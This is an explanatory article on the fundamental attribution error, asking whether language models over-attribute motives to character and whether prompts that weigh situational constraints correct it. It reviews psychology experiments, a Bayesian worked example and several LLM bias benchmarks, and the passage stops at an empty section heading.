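# Prompting language models to weigh situational constraints before attributing motives

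## What is dispositional over-attribution, and why might a language model do it?

Dispositional over-attribution is the habit of inferring more about a person's character or wishes from an act than the act and its circumstances justify. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly under the names "fundamental attribution error" and "correspondence bias". Large language models (LLMs) learn from human-written text, and people now use them to explain and judge other people's actions. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether the models' answers show the same habit, and whether rewording the prompt can correct it.

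An accountant signs a misleading financial report after her manager threatens to dismiss her. Someone describes this to a language model and asks why she signed. The model might answer that she was greedy, that she was afraid of losing her job, or that the threat pushed her hard but she also cared less about accurate accounts than a colleague who would have refused. The description mentions no bonus, debts or earlier fraud. The only evidence for greed is that she signed, and many honest people would have signed under the same threat.

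Greed is a disposition, meaning a lasting feature of a person, such as a trait, value or wish, that someone uses to explain what the person did. The threat is a situational constraint, meaning a circumstance that limits what a person could do or makes one act likely whatever they want. Orders and missing information can also be constraints. A motive attribution is a claim about what someone wanted or aimed to achieve by acting.

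Fear of losing a job involves a motive too, since the accountant wants to keep hers. Why count that answer as situational? A theory that Edward Jones and Keith Davis published in 1965 helps here. As Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, summarize it, an inference from an act to a person tells us something to the extent that it sets the person apart from the average. Nearly everyone wants to keep their job, so that wish hardly distinguishes the accountant from anyone else in her chair. Greed would distinguish her, and a model that answers "greed" on this evidence has over-attributed. The mixed answer may over-attribute as well, by less, because nothing in the story compares her with a braver colleague. (How far a threat of a given strength should move the inference is a question about probabilities.)

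### The assigned essay

Jones and Harris measured dispositional over-attribution in an experiment on political attitudes. They gave 51 Duke University students an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba, presented as another student's answer in a political science exam. The essay either defended or attacked Castro. The exam question, printed above it, showed whether the writer had chosen a side or the instructor had assigned one. Each reader then filled in a ten-item questionnaire as they thought the writer would honestly have done. Scores could range from 10 (extremely anti-Castro) to 70 (extremely pro-Castro).

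A second experiment, with 97 students, used a college debate in which the team's adviser either assigned the debater's side or let the debater choose. Students know that debaters often argue for things they don't believe, so the participants had an even clearer reason to discount the speech as evidence of the debater's views.

| What readers learned about the writer | Rating after pro-Castro text | Rating after anti-Castro text | Gap |
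|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer, writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Exam answer, instructor set the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |
| Debate speech, writer chose the side | 57.67 | 22.89 | 34.78 |
| Debate speech, adviser set the side | 41.33 | 23.74 | 17.59 |

Readers took the constraint into account but gave it too little weight. In both experiments, the gap between the two writers was about half as large when someone else had chosen the side, but half of it remained even though an instructor's choice of side carries no information about what the student believes. Readers knew about the constraint, since those who read the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

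Some readers in the debate experiment got a speech that wavered between the two sides. When a debater was ordered to defend Castro, wavering ought to suggest a dislike of Castro, because the debater didn't fully follow the order. Yet readers rated that debater at 33.00, more pro-Castro than the 23.74 they gave to debaters who had obeyed an order to attack him.

This is less clearly an "error" than textbooks suggest, and Jones and Harris had doubts themselves. Their writers couldn't choose a side but did choose their arguments, so a fluent defense of Castro might reflect some real sympathy. In a third experiment, they therefore gave the speaker a list of stock arguments about racial segregation, though the speaker could depart from it, and played the taped speech to 121 men. Assigned speeches still shifted the ratings of the speaker's attitude. On a scale from 15 (for segregation) to 105 (against),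 a speaker from New Jersey averaged 59.73 after arguing for it and 89.50 after arguing against it. Jones and Harris concluded that people "perhaps" give constraints less weight than a rational analysis would. They were right to hedge, because the size of the mistake depends on how much an assigned speech reveals about its author, which they did not measure.

Individual ratings of the student who had to defend Castro also varied far more than those in any other group of the exam experiment. Some readers almost entirely dismissed the essay as evidence of the student's views, while others took it close to face value.

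The basic assigned-essay result has held up. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychological findings on large samples, and several of the effects disappeared, but this one remained. On a 15-point scale of support for the death penalty, the 7,197 participants rated a writer who had to argue for it at 10.98 and one who had to argue against it at 4.45. They also expected the writers to take much the same positions when free to speak their minds (10.17 and 4.96). The second rating matters because it is a prediction of what the person will do once the constraint is gone.

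In 1977, the social psychologist Lee Ross named this habit the fundamental attribution error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024) quotes his definition: the tendency "to underestimate the impact of situational factors" and to overestimate dispositional ones. Many later psychologists preferred the name "correspondence bias", which refers to observers inferring a trait that corresponds to the act.

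Research on obedience offers a closer parallel to a misleading report than attitudes toward Castro do. *Individual Differences in Correspondence Bias* (Scopelliti, Min and colleagues, 2018) reviews this research, including a 1974 study in which observers first read how strongly situational pressure had affected people in Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an experimenter told participants to give someone electric shocks. The observers still ascribed bad character to people who had obeyed up to the highest voltage in a repeat of the experiment.

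### Why a model might pick up the habit

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, which is full of explanations of why people did things. If those explanations favor character, the most likely continuation of "she signed because" will too. Developers later tune the model on example answers and on ratings from people who compare its replies. Raters who also favor character explanations may find "she was greedy" the more satisfying answer, and the tuning then makes such answers more common.

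One hypothesis is that language models learn dispositional over-attribution from human text and human ratings. Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, state that models trained on human writing are likely to reproduce human attributions. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that training a model to match human preferences may itself spread bias. The same paper says that such training reduces overt biases but leaves covert ones in place, although its examples of this concern attitudes to race and body weight rather than motives.

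There is decent evidence that dispositional over-attribution shows up in text. Simply Psychology's *Fundamental Attribution Error* describes a 1994 comparison by Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng of newspaper reports on the same murders. English-language papers focused on the killer's disturbed personality or temper, while Chinese-language papers focused on relationships, rivalry and pressure. An earlier study by Joan Miller found that American adults favored dispositional explanations and Indian adults situational ones, but eight-year-olds, the youngest children she tested, showed no such difference. People seem to learn the habit as they grow up. If so, there is no single human tendency for a model to inherit, and what it picks up would depend heavily on whose writing it learned from.

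The best experiment on where models' biases come from gives only indirect support. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models, trained each on its own set of example instructions and on the other model's set, and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data did. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. The pattern is modest but clear, and it recurred in a second pair of models. It suggests that bias in general comes mainly from pretraining rather than instruction data, but it doesn't show what human ratings add.

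For the fundamental attribution error, however, those models scored almost exactly zero, with averages between −0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. These scores are not good evidence against the hypothesis, because the test measures actor-observer asymmetry, the tendency to excuse one's own conduct by circumstances and blame other people's on their faults. The test, from Malberg and colleagues, describes a controversial act, casts the model as either the person who acted or an observer, and asks it to choose between dispositional and situational explanations. The score is the difference between the two roles. A model that blamed character equally in both roles would score zero, however unfair its answers were to the accountant. Other tests give different results. In one, from *Talent or Luck?* (Raj and colleagues, 2025), larger Llama models leaned more toward internal causes than smaller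 ones did.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) provides evidence against any simple version of inheritance. It compared how five models and two groups of people judged a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models largely matched people on the physician's moral character, but not on the motives. In the main comparison, people rated the physician's wish to help others about the same whether the physician reported the fraud or kept quiet (a change of −0.01 on a six-point scale with reporting), while every model rated it 0.65 to 3.52 points higher when the physician reported. People also attributed more hostility toward colleagues to the physician who reported, but the models' ratings showed little or no consistent rise. The study shows that a model can agree with people about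 someone's moral character while attributing different motives to that person. It can't show whether models neglect constraints, because nobody threatened this physician.

### Prompts, and what is at stake

A prompt is the text someone gives a model to respond to, such as the accountant's story followed by a question. A debiasing prompt is an instruction added to that text to reduce a systematic error without changing the model. For the accountant's story, it might read, "Before answering, list everything in the situation that limited her options." Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. The simplest way to get it is to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

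Salemi and colleagues give an example in which a Twitter user posts a link for anyone whose horses need shelter from a wildfire. When told only to reason step by step, the model Llama 3 concluded that the user was asking for help. When the researchers directed its reasoning to the user's goal, it correctly answered that the user was offering help. The first answer misread what the user wanted, and no constraint acted on the user, so an instruction that only told the model to consider circumstances would have been the wrong remedy.

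These details matter when someone uses a model to infer people's values from their behavior. An over-attributing model treats behavior that came only from pressure as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose it records that the accountant "values money over honesty" and leaves out the threat. Anyone who later relies on that record will expect her to falsify accounts even when nobody is threatening her. People make the same mistake, with real consequences. Scopelliti and colleagues built a questionnaire that measures how prone a person is to the bias. Its scores predicted who would believe a coerced confession, who would blame someone for a harmful accident, and who would fail to allow for a job's difficulty when rating performance. Like the accountant's signature, a coerced confession is made under pressure, and a listener who believes it treats it as a free statement.

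The opposite mistake is over-correction, which means giving the circumstances so much weight that you end up ignoring real evidence about the person. If the accountant had proposed the false figures herself a week before the threat, an answer that mentioned only her fear would also be wrong.

A model's judgment is the conclusion it expresses in ratings, forced choices and predictions, while its explanation is the prose it gives for the accountant's behavior or for its own judgment. A debiasing prompt could add a sympathetic sentence about the threat to the explanation without changing the rating of her greed. Wu and Dreher point out that the reasons a model writes down need not reflect what shaped its answer, so a better explanation is not by itself evidence of a better judgment.

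## How much should a constraint change what we infer about a person?

An answer about the accountant can only be too hard or too soft on her compared with some correct answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a way to work one out. Write G for the hypothesis that she is the kind of person who would mislead investors for gain, and S for the fact that she signed. Then

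P(G | S) = P(S | G) × P(G) ÷ P(S)

P(G) is the probability of G before we know whether she signed, P(S | G) is the probability that she signs if G is true, and P(S) is the overall probability that she signs.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 accountants in similar jobs would mislead for gain, so P(G) is 0.2. Without a threat, each of those 200 signs with probability 0.8, and each of the other 800 with probability 0.1, perhaps because they trust the manager or don't read carefully. Under a threat of dismissal, the probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.6.

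| | Signers among the 200 who would mislead for gain | Signers among the other 800 | Probability that a signer would mislead for gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Threat of dismissal | 180 | 480 | 27% |

The threat hardly changes what the 200 do, but it matters because it makes so many of the other 800 sign too. People who would mislead for gain are eight times as likely to sign as the others without the threat, but only one and a half times as likely with it, so a signature no longer separates the two groups well.

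If a model's estimate stays at 67% after it reads about the threat, the model has over-attributed. Dropping to 20% is an over-correction because it treats the signature as no evidence at all, and going below 20% treats the signature as evidence in her favor. Small differences from 27% don't matter when the inputs are guesses.

Over-correction causes a larger error when there is other evidence about the person. Suppose again that the accountant proposed the false figures herself a week before the threat. If 30% of the people who would mislead for gain make such a proposal, and 2% of the rest do, then about 54 of the 180 signers in the first group and 10 of the 480 in the second will have made one. The probability that she would mislead for gain rises to about 85%, so an answer near 20% would be far too low. This calculation assumes that, within each group, people who make such proposals are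 no more likely than others to sign under threat.

The 27% depends heavily on the share of other accountants who would give in. It rises to 43% if only 30% of them would, and falls to 20% if 90% would. Two careful readers who disagree only about how frightening the threat was can therefore reach quite different conclusions about her.

### Is the "error" an error?

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed the discounting principle, which says that people give a cause less weight in explaining an event when another plausible cause is also present. How much less depends on how the causes combine. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, use the example of a phone that won't charge because either the phone is broken or the outlet is dead. Once you learn that the outlet is dead, you have no reason left to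 suspect the phone. Kelley called this a case of multiple sufficient causes, since each cause could produce the effect alone. When an effect needs both causes, finding one gives no reason to rule out the other. If someone would sign a statement only if they were threatened and also had a weak commitment to accurate accounts, then their signature is evidence of both.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* that psychologists who treat the assigned-essay result as a plain mistake have to assume that a threat or an instructor's order completely determines what a person does. Real orders are weaker than that. They cite a 1980 study by Steven Sherman in which fewer than 70% of students complied when told to write an essay supporting a controversial school policy. The students who hate a position most are presumably the most likely to refuse,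 so an essay that someone did write is some evidence that its author doesn't hate the position.

Their model puts this into one equation. If a is the probability of an act, s the pressure of the situation and d the person's disposition, then

log(a ÷ (1 − a)) = s + d

Positive numbers make the act more likely and negative numbers make it less likely. A museum visitor with a generosity of 1 donates 73% of the time when nobody is watching (s = 0) and 92% of the time when an attendant's presence adds 1.5. An observer who sees a donation infers the visitor's generosity from it, starting from the spread of generosity in the population. With average generosity set at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Walker and colleagues calculate that an unpressured donation should raise the estimate to 0.39. A donation made against strong pressure should raise it to 0.75, and one made under equally strong pressure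 to give should raise it only to 0.08. The estimate rises less as the pressure to give grows, but the increase nearly disappears only when almost everyone would comply. To discount an assigned essay almost completely, a reader would have to believe that more than 98% of neutral writers would comply with the assignment.

For the Castro essays, they assumed that 88% would, and the model's conclusions from assigned essays were then weaker but still clear, like those of the readers in Jones and Harris. The 88% is close to readers' own estimates, which averaged 85% in a 1995 replication of the Castro study. Those readers' conclusions about the writer were consistent with their estimates.

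This match is weaker support than it looks because the model produces partial discounting under almost any sensible settings. It fits both readers who discount the right amount and readers who discount half as much as they should. Walker and colleagues say they matched the shape of the results, not their size. They also concede that one could make any judgment look rational by assuming that people underestimate the influence of situations, which would only rename the bias.

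Other experiments on people's attitudes are a harder test of the account. In a 1982 study by George Quattrone, readers learned an author's real opinion on legalizing marijuana and then judged whether the experimenters had put pressure on the author. Even when the opinion fully accounted for the essay, readers inferred some pressure in the same direction. The equation produces this result because it treats s and d alike, but a general habit of neglecting situations would not. In a 1971 study by Edward Jones and others, readers saw strong and weak essays. When they thought the experimenter had assigned the side, they took a weak essay for legalization as a sign that its author opposed legalization. People read lukewarm letters of recommendation in the same way, and the model produces the same inference.

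The best evidence for the rational account concerns skill rather than motives. In a 2021 study by Walker and Vul, one group estimated how many people would land a coin in containers of various sizes, such as a shot glass or a paddling pool. A second group saw a player hit or miss and judged how skilled the player was. The second group's judgments followed the model's predictions when the researchers used the first group's estimates as the strength of the situation. Those estimates could be wrong, but they came from different people than the skill judgments did.

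However, *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* reports three studies in which uncertainty about the situation can't explain the bias, because participants had full information about the situation and its effect on behavior. The bias persisted even when avoiding it took only subtraction, and neither training nor warnings eliminated it. It also appeared in judgments of inanimate objects. People who know how much the situation contributed and still don't subtract it are making a mistake by any standard.

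Walker and colleagues also set aside two bodies of work. One shows that people draw stronger conclusions about character when a second task distracts them. Distraction gives nobody new information about the person being judged, so it shouldn't change the verdict unless it interferes with the reasoning. The other concerns social roles that give one person an advantage over another, which would require a model of several people at once. Jones and Harris's own results raise a further doubt, because readers discounted an adviser's order to a debater hardly more than an exam question, though the order ought to bind more tightly. (The students and texts differed, so this is only suggestive.)

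The rational account is probably right that some inference from a constrained act is legitimate, but it does not show that people infer the correct amount. A test of a language model should therefore allow the model to infer something from what the accountant did under threat. A test that required it to infer nothing would give its top score to an answer of 20%, which is an over-correction.

People make that mistake as well. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977) studied how people judge the causes of events in general. They proposed that people search only until they have found a minimal set of causes sufficient for the effect, then ignore or dismiss the rest. In support, they cite two earlier experiments in which participants who knew that one cause was present were confident that the other was absent. Someone using this shortcut to judge the accountant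 would go from "the threat was enough to explain it" to "so she isn't greedy", which doesn't follow. In their last experiment, the tendency weakened when participants had more motivation and had to confront their own discounting. A prompt that tells a model to look for circumstances could lead it to use the same shortcut, since it may stop searching once it finds one good circumstance.

### Reasons don't sort into person and situation

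The psychologist Bertram Malle has long argued that people's explanations of deliberate acts don't divide into ones about the person and ones about the situation, a division that everything so far has assumed. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, contrast "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well" with "Anne was nervous because she wanted to do well". In the first sentence, the wish is a reason, which Anne had in mind when she decided to study. In the second, it is only a cause of her nervousness, which she didn't choose. People explain unintentional behavior by causes, much as they would explain a landslide. They explain intentional behavior mostly by reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the person acted on. Sometimes they cite what led to those reasons, such as upbringing, temperament or local custom, which Malle calls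 the causal history of the reasons.

Both reasons and their causal histories can mention either the person or the circumstances. The accountant's case gives an example of each combination:

| | Mentions the person | Mentions the circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Reason she acted on | She wanted to keep her job | Her manager was going to dismiss her |
| Background to her reasons | She is timid | Nobody at that firm refuses a manager |

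The traditional scheme puts two explanations of why someone yelled, "he broke the window" and "it was so hot outside," in the same category because both mention the situation. But the broken window was the person's reason for yelling, and the heat was not. Knobe and Malle (2002) ask where one would put "He ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room," since the thought is in his head but is about the room.

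A small change of wording can move an explanation from one category to the other. "She signed because her manager was going to dismiss her" and "She signed because she thought her manager was going to dismiss her" give the same reason, but an evaluator who counts mentions of the situation might credit only the first. As Malle and colleagues explain, adding "she thought" distances the speaker from the belief and hints that the threat may not have been real.

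How researchers ask people to explain behavior also affects what they find. Malle and colleagues report a review of 173 studies of actor-observer asymmetry, in which the average effect was close to zero. The effect averaged a modest 0.32 standard deviations in the 20 studies that let people explain in their own words instead of rating person and situation on scales. In the first of their own experiments, 139 students recalled behavior they had tried to explain. The students rarely cited traits, averaging 0.27 trait explanations per behavior, compared with 1.70 other explanations that referred to the person or the person's background.

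None of this changes the 27%. Malle (2003) notes in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations* that "attribution" can mean either inferring a trait from behavior or explaining the behavior. The Bayesian calculation concerns the inference. Someone can explain the signature by the accountant's fear and still need to estimate how likely she is to mislead for gain next year. Korman and Malle (2016) observe in *Grasping for Traits or Reasons* that research on traits has mostly asked people to describe persons, while research on mental states has asked them to explain ordinary behavior, so each field's findings reflect what it asked people to do.

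The objection matters for debiasing prompts because "List the situational factors" could lead a model to list the threat, the firm's customs and the hot weather together, without marking which of them the accountant acted on. Suppose the manager's threat came in a letter the accountant hadn't opened. The threat would still be one of her circumstances, but it couldn't have been her reason, so the probability should stay at 67%. A model would be wrong to judge her more leniently because the threat was on its list.

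Better questions would be closer to the way people explain deliberate acts. What did she know when she signed? What did she expect to happen if she refused? Would someone with no interest in misleading anyone have signed for the same reason? The answer to the last question would be a non-numerical estimate of the 0.6 in the calculation. In *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, Malle (2000) separates traits, passing internal states, social roles and situational causes for researchers who classify explanations by hand, and a prompt could use the same categories.

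### What behavior alone can't settle

Even with all the right questions, a model would have to rely on assumptions that no amount of watching the accountant could supply. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result of this kind about machines that try to infer people's preferences from their behavior. In their setup, the machine already knows exactly what the person would do in every possible state of the world, so further watching would not help.

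The observer has to split a person's behavior into two parts. A *reward function* scores each action in each state by how much the person wants it. A *planner* turns those wants into actions, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. But for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. This is true because a planner can be defined to produce the observed behavior no matter what reward function it receives.

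The accountant may value honest accounts above her job and have panicked, or she may value her job more and have chosen calmly. If both descriptions match everything she would ever do, we can't tell from her behavior which is true. More far-fetched descriptions could fit too. She may want nothing and sign like a machine. She may be perfectly rational and have wanted, at each moment, to do exactly what she did. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does and always fail to get it.

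Preferring simple hypotheses, as scientists usually do to rule out silly ones, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and on that measure the silly candidates are among the simplest. If we also reverse all the wants in any sensible account of a person, and reverse the planner so that it aims at the opposite of what it receives, the behavior stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue at length, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the silly ones.

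People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and lapses all day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that they didn't learn these "normative assumptions" from observation. The accountant's calculation depends on several of them. Assigning a probability of 0.6 to an honest person's signing under threat assumes that people want to keep their jobs, understand threats and act to avoid losses. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few such assumptions, enough data might settle the rest. A language model presumably learns many of these assumptions from human text.

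This limits what a debiasing prompt can do. A prompt can get a model to take account of the threat in the story, and that may be enough to bring its answer from 67% to about 27%. But telling the model to think harder about the circumstances gives it no new evidence about the accountant. To move well away from 27% in either direction, someone has to find out more, such as that eight colleagues faced the same threat and refused, or that she corrected the report the day after her manager left. If the prompt includes such a fact, the answer should change, but the change would reflect the new evidence rather than a reduction in the model's bias.

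The same holds for circumstances that a model makes up. A model asked to consider what else might have been going on may suggest a sick child or a large mortgage. These are possibilities, and the 0.6 already allows for the usual range of such circumstances. A model that treats them as facts about this accountant will over-correct.

Nobody knows the true inputs for a story like hers, so a test can rarely score a model against an exact probability, but it is easier to check whether the model's probabilities fall in the right order. Other things being equal, the probability that she would mislead for gain should be highest when she signed freely, lower when she signed under threat, and lower still or the same when nobody knows whether she signed. The section on telling a changed judgment from a changed explanation covers tests that build on this order.

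## Do language models blame character too much?

A model that handles constraints well should judge the accountant more harshly if she signed freely than if she signed under threat. Hardly anyone has tested models that way. Researchers have mostly asked models to explain acts or outcomes without varying the pressure on the person, and the results are mixed on whether models blame character too much or too little. Some larger models attribute more to the person than smaller ones do, and some models are kinder than human raters. Among three Llama models, the larger ones look worse on one test and better on another.

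### One act, two roles

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, including the fundamental attribution error. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 pairs of questions for each bias by filling gaps in a template, using 200 situations that a manager might face. Each pair on the attribution error uses the actor-and-observer test from the first section. Each tested model can reason freely before choosing an answer on a seven-point scale.

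For most of the 30 biases, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so answers of 6 and 5 give 0.17. A positive score means the model favored circumstances when it was the actor and character when it was the observer. The 20 models averaged 0.10, and a program that answered at random scored 0.03. WizardLM-2 8x22B scored highest, at 0.23. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both scored 0.18, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.00. The framing effect, in which a change of wording changes the answer, averaged 0.41 on the same scale. By this measure, the typical model of 2024 blamed character slightly more as the observer than as the actor.

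The measure divides by the larger answer, so a one-point gap counts for 0.5 at the bottom of the scale and 0.14 at the top. It also averages positive and negative scores, which lets opposite errors cancel out. A more basic problem is that the test keeps the circumstances of the act the same in both versions, so it can't show whether a model gives a threat or an order enough weight. Nobody knows which explanation of an invented manager's conduct is right, either.

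A neighboring test in the same collection found a larger effect. It told the model that it had succeeded or failed at a task and asked how far internal factors explained the result. GPT-4o scored 0.59, which means that it credited itself for success far more than it blamed itself for failure. The average was 0.21. This is a result about the causes of a model's own imagined performance, so it says little about how the model would judge an accountant. (The section on arguing the other side covers how AI agents' roles affect whom they blame for a failed task.)

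### Exams failed and prizes won

*Talent or Luck?* is also about the causes of success and failure, but other people's. Raj and colleagues built 140,000 prompts from 400 templates in ten areas of life, such as education, sports and healthcare. A typical prompt names a person, gives a nationality, race or religion, and reports that the person won a competition or failed a class. The model then chooses among four causes, and the researchers compute

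d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

where each term is the probability that the model gives to that cause. A model that put 0.4 on effort, 0.3 on ability, 0.2 on difficulty and 0.1 on luck would score 0.4. Positive scores favor internal causes and negative scores favor external ones.

Aya Expanse 8B explained both success and failure mainly by difficulty and luck. Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B relied most on effort and least on difficulty. These models come from different developers, so Raj and colleagues also compared three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smaller two leaned toward external causes, especially for failure. The largest leaned toward effort and ability, and it gave more external explanations for success than for failure. The 70B model would therefore be less likely than the 1B model to attribute a student's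 failure to circumstances. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the three models belong to different releases of Llama.

That is dispositional over-attribution only in a loose sense. Ability is a lasting trait, but a lack of effort on one exam needn't reflect anything lasting about a student, and neither is a motive. Raj and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts give too little context to settle which explanation is right. Students who fail often haven't studied, so a shift toward internal causes could make the explanations more accurate.

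Two of their other findings are harder to excuse. First, the explanation changed with the person's identity even when the event stayed the same. Failures by Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people often drew internal explanations. Knowing someone's nationality gives you almost no information about why they failed a programming class, so it shouldn't change the answer. This is a social bias rather than a general tendency to blame character, and it can make a model too harsh on one group and too lenient on another. Second, some of the variation is instability. Changing "a Greek" to "who is Greek", and likewise for other nationalities, altered Llama 3.3 70B's choice in 1% to 20% of cases, depending on the nationality and the area of life.

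The second finding comes from prompts in which two people fail the same task. Aya, Qwen and Llama all attributed the first person's failure to effort or ability more than they did when that person failed alone. If a second student fails the same exam, you have some reason to suspect the exam, so the models should have blamed the first person less. Raj and colleagues count the shift as undesirable because it adds blame, but it may also be the closest thing in their data to neglecting situational evidence. They didn't design the comparison to measure that, and stereotypes about the pair could have contributed.

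### The same Llama models on another test

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models, including the same three Llama models, and on their test the trend runs the other way. They worked with psychologists to write scenarios for eight biases, including 20 scenarios for what they call overattribution. They illustrate this bias with a highly qualified job candidate who seems irritable and disengaged. The interviewer can ask whether something is wrong or conclude that the candidate is a poor fit, and the second answer counts as biased.

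Larger Llama models gave the biased answer less often (47% of the time for Llama 3.2 1B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16% for Llama 3.3 70B). Size was a less consistent guide in other families. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gave the biased answer more often than the 7-billion one (47% against 32%). Rates also differed widely between models of similar standing, such as GPT-4.1 (11%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (46%). The rate over all models and prompts was about 43%.

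The two Llama trends can both be real because the tests offer different kinds of answers. Asking an irritable candidate what is wrong is polite and has no downside, so a model could choose it and still suspect a bad temper. A question about why someone failed an exam has no such polite option. The 70B model might well treat the candidate gently and still attribute the failed exam to a lack of effort.

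Knipper and colleagues' scoring is rough. Software estimates the model's choice from the words around each option and counts an irrelevant answer as unbiased. Counting irrelevant answers this way would probably make small models look better, since they give such answers more often, so it is unlikely to explain why the small Llamas did worse.

Knipper and colleagues' most awkward result for anyone writing debiasing prompts is that overattribution rose with more detailed prompts. They put each scenario to the models at five levels of detail, from a bare question to a long prompt with subtasks, quality criteria and extra facts. The share of overattributing answers rose from 33% at the first level to 48% at the third, and was still 46% at the fifth. For the other seven biases, the fullest prompts did better than the barest. Prompts at the third and fourth levels often included instructions to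 consider each option carefully and be objective or fair. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew attention to the parts of the story that invite the bias. They didn't test that explanation, and their prompts never asked specifically about constraints.

### The physician who reported a fraud

In the most direct study on motives, Wu and Dreher found models judging people more generously than humans do. A prompt that pushed them toward circumstances would be a reasonable bet if models only ever blamed people too much. In the study's story, a physician, Dr. Schmitt, bills an insurer for services that patients never received. A colleague, Dr. Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities, or a national newspaper.

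Raters marked their agreement, from 1 to 6, with 12 statements about Bauer's motives (duty, helping others, self-interest and harming others) and 16 about Bauer's character. One group of 125 people read the story as something that had just happened on their own team, and another group of 742 read it as something they had heard about later. Wu and Dreher collected 8,000 sets of ratings from five models, in equal numbers for each version and ending. Their prompt told the model to answer as a German of a given age and gender would, without any prose, so the ratings come with no explanations and are strictly predictions of how a survey respondent would answer.

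The table uses the version set on the rater's own team. Its first two columns show how much a rating changed when Bauer reported the fraud, by any route, instead of keeping quiet.

| Rater | Wish to help others, change with reporting | Wish to harm others, change with reporting | Self-interest of a silent Bauer | Wish to harm others, newspaper only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | +0.66 | 3.80 | 3.68 |
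| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 | 3.05 | 1.32 |
| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 | 2.73 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 | 4.78 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.65 | +0.26 | 2.14 | 2.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 | 4.64 | 1.67 |

People and models differed on the wish to help others, as the first section described. The human estimate is uncertain (95% interval from −0.50 to 0.48), but even the top of that range is below the smallest increase in any model.

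The increase in the hostility people attributed to Bauer comes almost entirely from the newspaper case. They rated Bauer's wish to harm others at 2.06 for staying silent, 1.98 for telling the compliance department, and 3.68 for going to the press. The larger human group showed the same jump. This inference makes sense, because someone who could have told the hospital but told the whole country has made a choice that needs explaining. Most of the models gave similar ratings whether Bauer told the compliance department or the newspaper. DeepSeek-V3 rated Bauer's wish to help others at 4.86 for the compliance department and 4.79 for the newspaper, while people's ratings fell from 3.38 to 2.80. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the five models, was the exception, with its rating falling from 5.27 to 3.04.

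The models judged a physician who reported more charitably than people did. But when Bauer kept quiet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b rated Bauer as more self-interested than people did, although the story doesn't mention anything Bauer stood to gain. Gemini rated Bauer's sense of duty at 1.01 when Bauer kept quiet, and at the maximum of 6.00 in every simulated response when Bauer told the hospital or the authorities. A model can over-attribute by praising someone as well as by blaming them. These two models seem to infer a good motive from a good act and a selfish one from a bad act, which is close to correspondence bias in the literal sense.

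How much of this is error depends on whether the human ratings are the right standard. Perhaps Bauer did want to help others, and the human raters were too suspicious. The study can show that the models' ratings differ from people's, but there is no fact about Bauer's real motives to check either against.

People who thought Bauer wanted to harm others also tended to rate Bauer's character lower. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, so a prompt that changed a model's view of someone's motives might not change its rating of their character. The models gave both ratings in one response, so the link can't show which rating influenced the other. The two versions of the story made little difference to the models' ratings, which moved by less than 0.1, while the human group that heard about the events later rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower. The two human groups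 also differed in age and recruitment, so the story's wording may not explain the gap in their ratings.

A prompt such as "consider the pressures this person was under" would push all of these models toward situational explanations. That might help the 70B Llama with the failed exam. But in the case where Bauer went to the press, a model that already inferred little hostility could infer even less.

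### When a choice counts as a preference

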